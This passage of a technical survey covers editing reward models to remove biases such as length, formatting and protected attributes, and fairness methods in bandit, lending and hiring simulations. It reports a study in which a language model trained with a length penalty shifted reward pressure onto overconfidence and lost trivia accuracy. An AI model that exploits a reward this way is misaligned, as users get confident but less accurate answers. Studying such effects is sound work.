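*Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares three authors with the previous study, examines what happens when a language model trains on the edited reward. Let φ₁ to φ_K be features of an answer, such as length and expressed confidence, collected in a vector Φ. The paper fits the learned reward R to these features by least squares on a fixed set of audit data:

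g = G⁻¹E[ΦR], where G = E[ΦΦᵀ]

The coefficient gᵢ measures the reward's reliance on feature i. The edit subtracts that feature's fitted contribution:

R′ = R − gᵢφᵢ

Fitting the new reward to the same data gives

g′ = g − gᵢG⁻¹E[Φφᵢ] = g − gᵢeᵢ

where eᵢ has 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The last step holds because E[Φφᵢ] is column i of G. The reliance on feature i is therefore exactly zero on the audit data, and the other coefficients do not change. This makes the edit closer to coordinate deletion than to mean-difference removal.

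The guarantee applies only to the audit data. Training changes which answers the language model produces. If π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it, the best policy for reward R gives an answer y to prompt x with probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β)

If the reward is not linear in the features, fitting it to these new answers can give different coefficients. In one of the paper's examples, the reward includes the square of a feature, and that feature's fitted coefficient is 1.0 when the feature averages 0 in the audit data but −1.4 when it averages −1.5. With nothing else changed, subtracting the fitted contribution lowers the true reward after training if the fit uses the first dataset and raises it if the fit uses the second.

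A linear reward has the same coefficients on every dataset, so the reliance stays at zero, but training can still shift other features. If the starting model's features are normally distributed with covariance Σ and the reward's weights are c, the optimised policy's average features are Σc/β. Removing a weight a on length then changes average confidence by −ρa/β, where ρ is the covariance between length and confidence. With a = 1, β = 1 and ρ = −0.5, confidence rises by 0.5, although its weight is unchanged.

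### Why a fixed test set is not enough

The paper's impossibility theorem shows that no score computed only on the audit data can reliably distinguish a successful edit from a harmful one. This holds even if the score uses the true reward, which is unavailable in real tests.

The proof builds four cases that differ only in the starting language model. True quality is one feature, and the learned reward adds length and confidence to it with equal weights. The edit removes length. Since the audit data and both rewards are identical in all four cases, every audit score is identical too. With β = 1, the results after training are:

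| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better quality, but another feature shifts |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The theorem proves that such cases exist but does not show that they are common. It also assumes that the audit data differ from the starting model's own answers. If the audit answers come from that model and β is known, an engineer can reweight them by exp(R/β) to estimate the results of training. The estimate is unreliable if training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

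A matching theorem shows that measuring true quality and every other unwanted feature, under the policies trained on the original and edited rewards, is enough to tell the four outcomes apart. The proof is short because these measurements define the outcomes. Making the measurements is harder, because someone must list the unwanted features in advance and find a good measure of quality.

Rankings also don't reflect changes in the reward's scale. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect on training as halving β. When Fein and colleagues removed the uncertainty direction from one Skywork model, the average difference in reward between good and bad answers fell from 20.2 to 5.2, while accuracy on RewardBench 2 hardly changed. Unless β is adjusted, a language model trained on the edited reward would stay much closer to its starting point.

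### A length penalty that produced overconfidence

*Reward Bias Substitution* also reports a training experiment. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, minus a penalty of λ for every 100 tokens in the answer. They ran the training four times at each of three penalties:

| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
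| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Stated confidence also became less predictive of whether an answer was correct. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so testing only those would not have revealed the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes.

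The researchers interpret this as pressure shifting from length to confidence, since hedging takes extra words. Accuracy may also have fallen because shorter answers left out useful reasoning, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. The researchers chose a fixed penalty instead of fitting a coefficient to audit data, so the experiment did not directly test the projection.

They also retested a published method that adjusts scores for length after a reward model has produced them. With all prompts pooled, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation became negative in all four newer models, and in three of them it was stronger than before. The pooled figure was therefore misleading for best-of-N selection, which compares answers to the same prompt. On maths problems, the adjustment reduced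 the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices by 3.6 points.

The paper then surveys 30 published works on reducing such biases. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. The work of Fein and colleagues is among these five because AllenAI-Llama-8B made worse choices. Twelve others reported better quality after training or selection but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure quality at that stage. None of the 30 gave enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

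### Removing sparse features instead of one direction

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited reward models with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. They made 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain text and one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. They then found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, set them to zero and converted the result back into an internal vector.

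They tested the method on RM-Bench, where a model must prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. In the easy set the correct answer has better formatting, in the hard set the incorrect one does, and in the normal set the formatting is the same. The results for one Skywork model, an earlier version than those above, were:

| Edit | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
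| Subtract the average formatting difference | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% |
| Remove ten sparse features | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% |

On average across six models, removing sparse features raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the hard set and lowered it by 5.1 points on the easy set and 1.0 on the normal set. A fall on the easy set is expected, because formatting no longer helps the model as much. The Skywork model's accuracy was still 27 points higher on the easy set than on the hard set, down from 42 before the edit, so much of the bias remained.

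Sun and colleagues conclude from the poor results in the second row that an effective edit needs sparse features. But the edit in that row subtracted the same vector from every answer, including plain ones, and in this model it reversed the bias. A projection would subtract only the component that each answer has. The edit also changed earlier layers, whose outputs pass through further non-linear steps, whereas Fein and colleagues edited the end of the network. The comparison therefore does not show that sparse features work better than projection.

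The sparse method has its own drawbacks. In the layers the researchers used, rewriting the vectors changed scores by 0.65 to 1.14 on average before they removed any features. Features chosen for one model also transferred imperfectly to others. In a model called Tulu, using features taken from the Skywork model increased accuracy on the hard set from 33.9% to 62.3% but reduced accuracy on the easy set from 91.9% to 54.2%.

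In a small test of politeness, adding polite phrases to the worse answers reduced the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and editing the model raised it to 66.0%. Sun and colleagues tested only formatting and politeness, not protected attributes.

### Fairness constraints during training

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, by Choi and colleagues, addresses protected attributes directly by imposing demographic parity, equalised odds or counterfactual fairness during training, rather than editing a finished reward model. This requires retraining, but the constraint can target differences between groups that do not lie along a single direction.

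How much a fair reward helps depends on the language model that trains on it. Suppose two prompts differ only in a person's race, and every answer's scores under the two prompts differ by at most ε. Suppose also that the starting language model treats the prompts identically. In the formula for the best policy, the exponential term and the normalising total can each differ by a factor of at most exp(ε/β). The probability of any answer can therefore differ between the prompts by a factor of at most

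exp(2ε/β)

With ε = 0.24, about the average gap that Demir and colleagues found, this limit is 1.6 when β = 1 but about 120 when β = 0.1. A small tolerance in the reward can therefore allow large differences in behaviour if the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak. If the starting model already treats the groups differently, that difference remains even when ε = 0.

### Applying these results to race and sex

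Answers to the same prompt differ in length, but the person described in the prompt is the same for all of them. A reward gap between people that is equal for every answer does not affect training, so bias matters only when the reward favours different answers for different people.

Suppose a chatbot can recommend approving or refusing a loan:

| Prompt describes | Reward for approving | Reward for refusing | Average reward |
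|---|---|---|---|
| A man | 1.24 | 0 | 0.62 |
| A woman | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

The two groups have equal average rewards, so removing the average difference between them would change nothing. But if the starting model chooses each answer half the time and β = 1, the best policy recommends approval for 78% of the men and 68% of the women. The bias is in the combination of the person's sex and the recommendation, so an engineer using a linear reward would need to include a feature for that combination and set its weight to zero.

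Projecting a race direction out of a network's final vector has less predictable effects. The component along that direction can vary between answers to the same prompt, so removing it can change their ranking. Experiments would need to test whether the change reduces unequal treatment.

The results on length apply more directly when the protected attribute appears in the answer itself, as with the statement "I am a woman" in the tests by Kumar and colleagues, or the answers in African American Language in those by Mire and colleagues. An engineer could estimate a dialect direction from answers that differ in dialect but not in content, and project it out of the final vector. Training could then shift pressure onto correlated features such as formality or spelling. To test the edit, researchers would need to compare language models trained on the original and edited rewards, and measure dialect,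 these correlated features and the quality of the answers.

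## Simulations of fair decisions over time

When prejudice lowers one group's scores by a fixed amount, a system can estimate that amount and correct for it, although it will make some bad decisions while learning the estimate. A fixed correction fails if the prejudice changes with past decisions. In one lending simulation, both groups ended up with worse credit scores when the bank followed a fairness constraint than when it pursued only profit. Researchers do not appear to have tested projection in such a simulation yet.

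### A fixed penalty for one group

Coordinate deletion works best when an evaluation equals true merit plus a constant that depends only on group. Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, study this case as a bandit problem, in which a system picks repeatedly from the same options and learns only about the ones it picks. Each option has features x and a group z, which is 1 or −1. Its true reward is x·γ, but the system sees only

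y = x·γ + ωz + noise

where ω is the prejudice. A regression that includes z estimates the weights (γ, ω), and deleting the last weight leaves the true reward. Mean-difference removal would also erase any real difference in average merit between the groups.

Suppose merit depends on two skills, worth 0.6 and 0.7 per unit, and the prejudice ω is 0.2. A majority candidate with one unit of the first skill has a merit of 0.6 but scores 0.8 on average. A minority candidate with one unit of the second skill has a merit of 0.7 but scores 0.5 on average. An employer who hires only these two types learns their average scores ever more precisely, but not how much of the gap is due to prejudice. The employer could find out by also hiring minority candidates with half a unit of the first skill, who score 0.1 on average. Adding 0.8 and 0.1 cancels the prejudice and gives 1.5 times the value of the first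 skill, so that value is 0.6 and ω is 0.2. But each of these extra hires has a merit of only 0.3, which is 0.4 below the best candidate's.

Gaucher and colleagues measure this loss as regret, the total merit given up by not always picking the best option. Their algorithm works in phases and halves its margin of error, ε, in each one. Within each group, it drops options that score clearly below the group's best, which is safe because the prejudice doesn't affect rankings within a group. It also estimates ω using the mix of options that adds the least regret, and subtracts the estimated prejudice from every score. Once one group's best option leads the other's by more than 4ε, it drops the other group. If a better estimate of ω would add too much regret, it stops estimating and keeps picking the option that looks best.

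A rough calculation shows how much correcting for bias increases regret. Estimating ω to within ε takes about 1/ε² picks, each of which can lose a fixed amount of merit. After that, choosing the wrong group loses about ε per pick, or Tε over T picks. The total, 1/ε² + Tε, is smallest when ε is about T^(−1/3), so the regret grows as T^(2/3). With unbiased scores, the system can learn by comparing options that are all nearly the best, so each trial loses only about ε and the regret grows as T^(1/2). Over a million picks, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is 10,000 with biased scores and 1,000 with unbiased ones. Gaucher and colleagues prove that for some sets of options no algorithm can avoid the T^(2/3) growth.

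This bound depends on how much the two groups' features overlap, but not on the size of the prejudice. It contains a factor κ^(1/3), where κ is 1 if no plane through the origin separates the groups' features. If such a plane separates them by a margin half as large as the greatest distance of any option from it, κ is 9 and the bound roughly doubles. When the best option in one group is much better than every option in the other, a rough estimate of ω is enough and the correction adds little.

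All of this assumes that group membership has no effect on merit once the features are known. If minority candidates have a valuable skill that the employer doesn't record, the regression's single estimate of ω combines the skill's value with the prejudice.

### A bias that grows with past choices

Prejudice can also depend on who already works for the employer. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) models affinity bias, the tendency to favour people like oneself, in a firm whose new hires help to judge later candidates. A group's true average merit, μ, stays constant, but its observed average is μ·f(share), where the share is the group's proportion of the initial committee and past hires combined, and f never falls as the share rises.

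Suppose f(share) = share, so that each group's score is its true average multiplied by its share of past hires, and two groups have true averages of 0.4 and 0.6. When each group makes up half of past hires, they score 0.2 and 0.3, and doubling the scores recovers the true averages. If the first group later makes up 80% of past hires, the scores become 0.32 and 0.12. Doubling them gives 0.64 and 0.24, which makes the weaker group look far better. A correction fitted to early scores therefore fails if the system keeps learning from new ones.

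Faw and colleagues simulated these two groups over 20,000 hires, with 60 runs for each initial committee. Three standard bandit algorithms usually hired mostly from the weaker group if it dominated the initial committee, and sometimes did so even when the stronger group started with the larger share. The researchers also prove that regret can grow in proportion to the number of hires under one of these algorithms, UCB, which favours options with high or uncertain scores.

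The problem remains even if the system knows f exactly. If f(share) = share and a group makes up 5% of past hires, the system has to multiply that group's scores by 20, which multiplies the variance of their noise by 400. With K groups and the same f, the unavoidable regret is roughly K² times larger than with unbiased scores, ignoring logarithms.

The proposed remedy is to hire from each group in turn and drop a group only when its scores are clearly lower. Equal turns bring the shares close together, so the raw scores eventually rank the groups correctly even if f is unknown. The system must know in advance roughly how many hires it will make, and that number must be large.

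Group is the only feature in this model, so removing it from the reward would leave no basis for choosing between candidates. Under the remedy, the system ends up hiring from only the best group. Faw and colleagues consider the model reasonable when the groups are sets of skills but problematic when they are protected groups. For protected groups, they suggest a model that includes other information about each candidate.

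### A fairness constraint that lowered credit scores

In 2018 Lydia Liu and colleagues used a two-step lending model to study how fairness constraints affect borrowers' later credit scores. They showed that a constraint on a single decision may not help the group it is meant to protect. For example, suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's score by 1 point and a default lowers it by 2. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying then loses 0.2 points on average. If a bank achieves demographic parity by lending to more such people in the minority, the minority's average score falls.

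*Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) simulates a bank that makes two lending decisions. Applicants with scores of 0, 1 and 2 repay with probability 25%, 67% and 75%, whatever their group. In one scenario, repaying a loan raises the score by 1 in the advantaged group but lowers it by 1 in the disadvantaged group, whose members use up more of their resources to repay. The bank's profit doesn't depend on group, so coordinate deletion would change nothing.

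One simulation compared a bank that only maximises profit with one that must also meet a constraint adapted from Wen and colleagues. The constraint requires the two groups' discounted scores to differ by less than 0.05 among applicants who start with a score of at least 1. Both groups ended up with lower scores under the constrained bank, which made poor decisions about the advantaged group to bring that group's scores down to the other's level. The overall gap between the groups still did not shrink, because the constraint does not cover people who start at 0.

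Blandin and Kash instead put fairness into the reward:

reward = λ_D × profit + λ_Q × (sum of the groups' scores) + λ_F × (reduction in the accumulated gap)

If λ_Q = λ_F, a gain for the higher-scoring group increases the sum and the gap equally, so the two effects cancel. The bank then has no reason to give up profit unless the lower-scoring group benefits. The paper proves that the disadvantaged group cannot end up with lower scores than under profit maximisation. In this scenario, all four weight combinations that included both profit and fairness raised both groups' scores.

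The result depends on measuring benefit by credit scores. In this scenario, unless a disadvantaged borrower's score is already 0, a loan lowers it whether or not the borrower repays, while a refusal leaves it unchanged. Protecting that group's scores therefore means lending to it less. The same policy could look unfair under Wen and colleagues' criterion, which counts the loans each group receives.

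### Loans that a bank never makes

A bank can only learn whether applicants repay by lending to them. If it wrongly refuses most minority applicants, it never collects the evidence that would correct its estimates, and removing group membership from its reward doesn't supply that evidence.

In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem over ten quarters, using artificial applicants and adjustable amounts of bias. The bank saw everyone's outcome in the first quarter and only those of its borrowers afterwards. Three methods approved some borderline applicants as an experiment. One chose them at random, another gave more weight to those more likely to repay, and the third chose among people whose 95% confidence interval included the cut-off. A fourth method made no experimental loans but trained the model to count the estimated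 value of refused loans as well as the profit from approved ones.

With moderate bias in the recorded outcomes, counting refused loans reduced the gaps between the groups without reducing profit. The other methods gave results very similar to one another, so the simulation offers little evidence that experimental loans narrow the gaps. When the data had no bias, all the methods performed about equally well.

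Two of the paper's formulas conflict, so it is unclear why counting refused loans worked. The paper defines utility so that the bank gains by refusing someone who would default and loses by refusing someone who would repay. The training formula, as printed, reverses these signs. It also rewards the model for raising its estimate of repayment for anyone it refuses, which could itself change who gets a loan.

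Experimental lending can also give different decisions to applicants with identical records. Lee and colleagues warn that this may breach discrimination law, even if the experiments eventually lead to a fairer policy.

### A biased reward with added fairness objectives

The simulation closest to a test of projection is in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025), which includes deliberately biased rewards. A system considers up to 1,000 job applicants one at a time and builds a team of 100. The applicants follow Belgian population statistics, and the reward reflects how much each person would improve the team. Two other versions add a bonus of 0.1 to the reward, one for men and the other for Belgian men.

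Cimpean and colleagues kept the bonus and trained the system to pursue the reward together with demographic parity and individual fairness, which requires similar applicants to have similar chances. They calculated both fairness measures from recent decisions. A single network learned many policies with different trade-offs, so an employer could choose among them afterwards.

With these added objectives, most policies treated men and women similarly under all three rewards. The same was broadly true when men made up 70% of applicants and when foreign women made up only 5%. Individual fairness was higher with the biased rewards than with the unbiased one, a result the researchers call counterintuitive. The total reward was also slightly higher, perhaps just because it included the bonus.

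The comparison does not show how much unfairness the fairness objectives prevented, because every version included them. In a separate test with the unbiased reward, policies trained on the reward alone nearly met every group fairness criterion. They did worse on individual fairness, as did policies trained only for demographic parity.

The same researchers simulated a system that decides which card payments to check for fraud, basing the simulation on real transactions. The system had to treat customers from two continents fairly, although their fraud rates differed. A bonus of 0.1 for payments from one continent hardly changed the fairness measures when the system was also trained for fairness. But the criteria conflicted more than in hiring. Among policies trained only on the reward, small differences in reward came with large differences in equal opportunity.

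Results also depended on how many past decisions the fairness measures covered. Longer windows led to better group fairness in the fraud simulation. However, Cimpean and colleagues point out that fairness over a long window does not guarantee fairness over shorter periods within it. A system could favour one continent for the first half of the window and the other for the second.

### Learning fair behaviour from demonstrations

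In *Fair Policy Learning*, Tennison Liu (2021) tried to learn a fair treatment policy from the hospital records of 19,585 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, clinicians had chosen one of 25 combinations of fluid and drug doses. The method, Fair-PoLe, estimates a long-term value for each treatment that makes the clinicians' choices probable, then calculates the reward these values imply. It adds a penalty if the discounted total of this reward depends on sex among patients with the same outcome (alive or dead 90 days after discharge).

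| Method | Agreement with clinicians | Dependence on sex (lower is fairer) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 2.97 ± 2.12 |
| Fairness penalty on each action | 81.3% | 3.23 ± 2.57 |
| Fairness penalty on the discounted total | 79.4% | 2.65 ± 1.69 |

The differences in the last column are much smaller than the reported spread over ten runs, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that Fair-PoLe improved fairness, while agreement with the clinicians fell by almost 5 points. The fairness measure also adds up rewards over the treatments patients actually received. The penalty can change the rewards the method assigns to those treatments, but the measure doesn't show how men and women would fare under the new policy.

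Liu mentions covariance as a simpler penalty, which would make the method similar to projection. With a linear reward, zero covariance between total reward and sex means that the weights are orthogonal to the difference between men's and women's average discounted features. Mean-difference removal would meet this condition exactly if applied to whole treatment sequences. The sepsis experiment used a more general measure that also detects non-linear dependence.

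Demonstrations can also reveal a preference for fairness. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer how much weight an expert gives to accuracy, demographic parity, equal opportunity and related measures. Their method starts with a random classifier and finds the weights that best distinguish the expert's results from the classifier's. It then trains a new classifier to maximise the measures under those weights, adds its results to the comparison, and repeats until the expert's results are hard to tell from the classifiers'. The classifier must treat people with the same features alike, whatever their true outcomes, because otherwise the method would treat the expert's honest mistakes as deliberate choices.

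The tests used four existing algorithms with known aims as experts. When the expert aimed for demographic parity, the method gave that measure a high weight. Classifiers built for Mississippi with weights learned from Massachusetts income data were mostly closer to an expert trained in Mississippi than direct copies of the Massachusetts decisions were. But each decision stood alone, so the study doesn't test fairness over time. Blandin and Kash warn that the method can learn an expert's bias. Projection would be a crude remedy, because deleting every group-related term would also delete the preference for fairness.

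### The missing experiment

No published study appears to learn a reward in a multi-step problem, project a protected attribute out of it and then measure how each group fares. Wen and colleagues' lending model would suit such an experiment, because the true reward is known and each decision changes an applicant's credit record. Researchers could run it in five steps:

1. Simulate annotators who compare lending decisions by expected profit but subtract a fixed amount for minority applicants.
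2. Fit one reward to their choices with group membership among the features and another without it.
3. Make copies of each reward and apply coordinate deletion, mean-difference removal, removal of a random direction or no edit.
4. Train a policy on each copy and run it for many rounds.
5. Measure each group's loans, defaults and credit records, and the bank's profit under the true reward.

Removing a random direction would show whether any improvement came from removing the protected direction or from disturbing the reward at all. The researchers could then vary the groups' starting records, their responses to decisions and the strength of proxies such as postcode. If the groups start and respond alike, the fit includes group membership and the policy doesn't break ties by group, then by the earlier proofs coordinate deletion should remove the disparity. The experiment would be most informative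 where these conditions fail slightly, because small differences between groups can add up over many rounds.

The effect of the edit also depends on when it is made. Suppose two applicants both have α = 3 and β = 1, which gives an estimated repayment chance of 0.75. The bank lends when the estimate is above 0.7, but prejudice in its reward raises the cut-off to 0.8 for the minority applicant. After two refusals with τ = 0.5, that applicant's estimate falls to 0.60, while the majority applicant repays two loans and reaches 0.83. If an engineer then removes the prejudice, the cut-off is 0.7 for both, but the bank still refuses the minority applicant. An experiment that edits the reward only before the first decision would not show this effect.

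### Who chooses the dynamics

Any such result would depend on the designers' assumptions about how people respond to decisions. A refusal damages an applicant's record in Wen and colleagues' model, but in Blandin and Kash's scenario a refusal protects a disadvantaged applicant's score and a repaid loan lowers it. Lending more to the minority can therefore improve the group's records in the first simulation and worsen them in the second. The hiring simulation by Cimpean and colleagues draws applicants from a fixed population, so it cannot show whether repeated rejection discourages people from applying or from training for the job.

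Simulations can show that a method fails under stated assumptions and which assumption causes the failure, but not which assumptions fit real borrowers. Lee and colleagues used artificial data partly because real records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Without that information, it is also hard to check a simulated bank against a real one. A lender could collect some of this data by approving some borderline applicants at random and tracking the credit records of those it accepted and those it refused.
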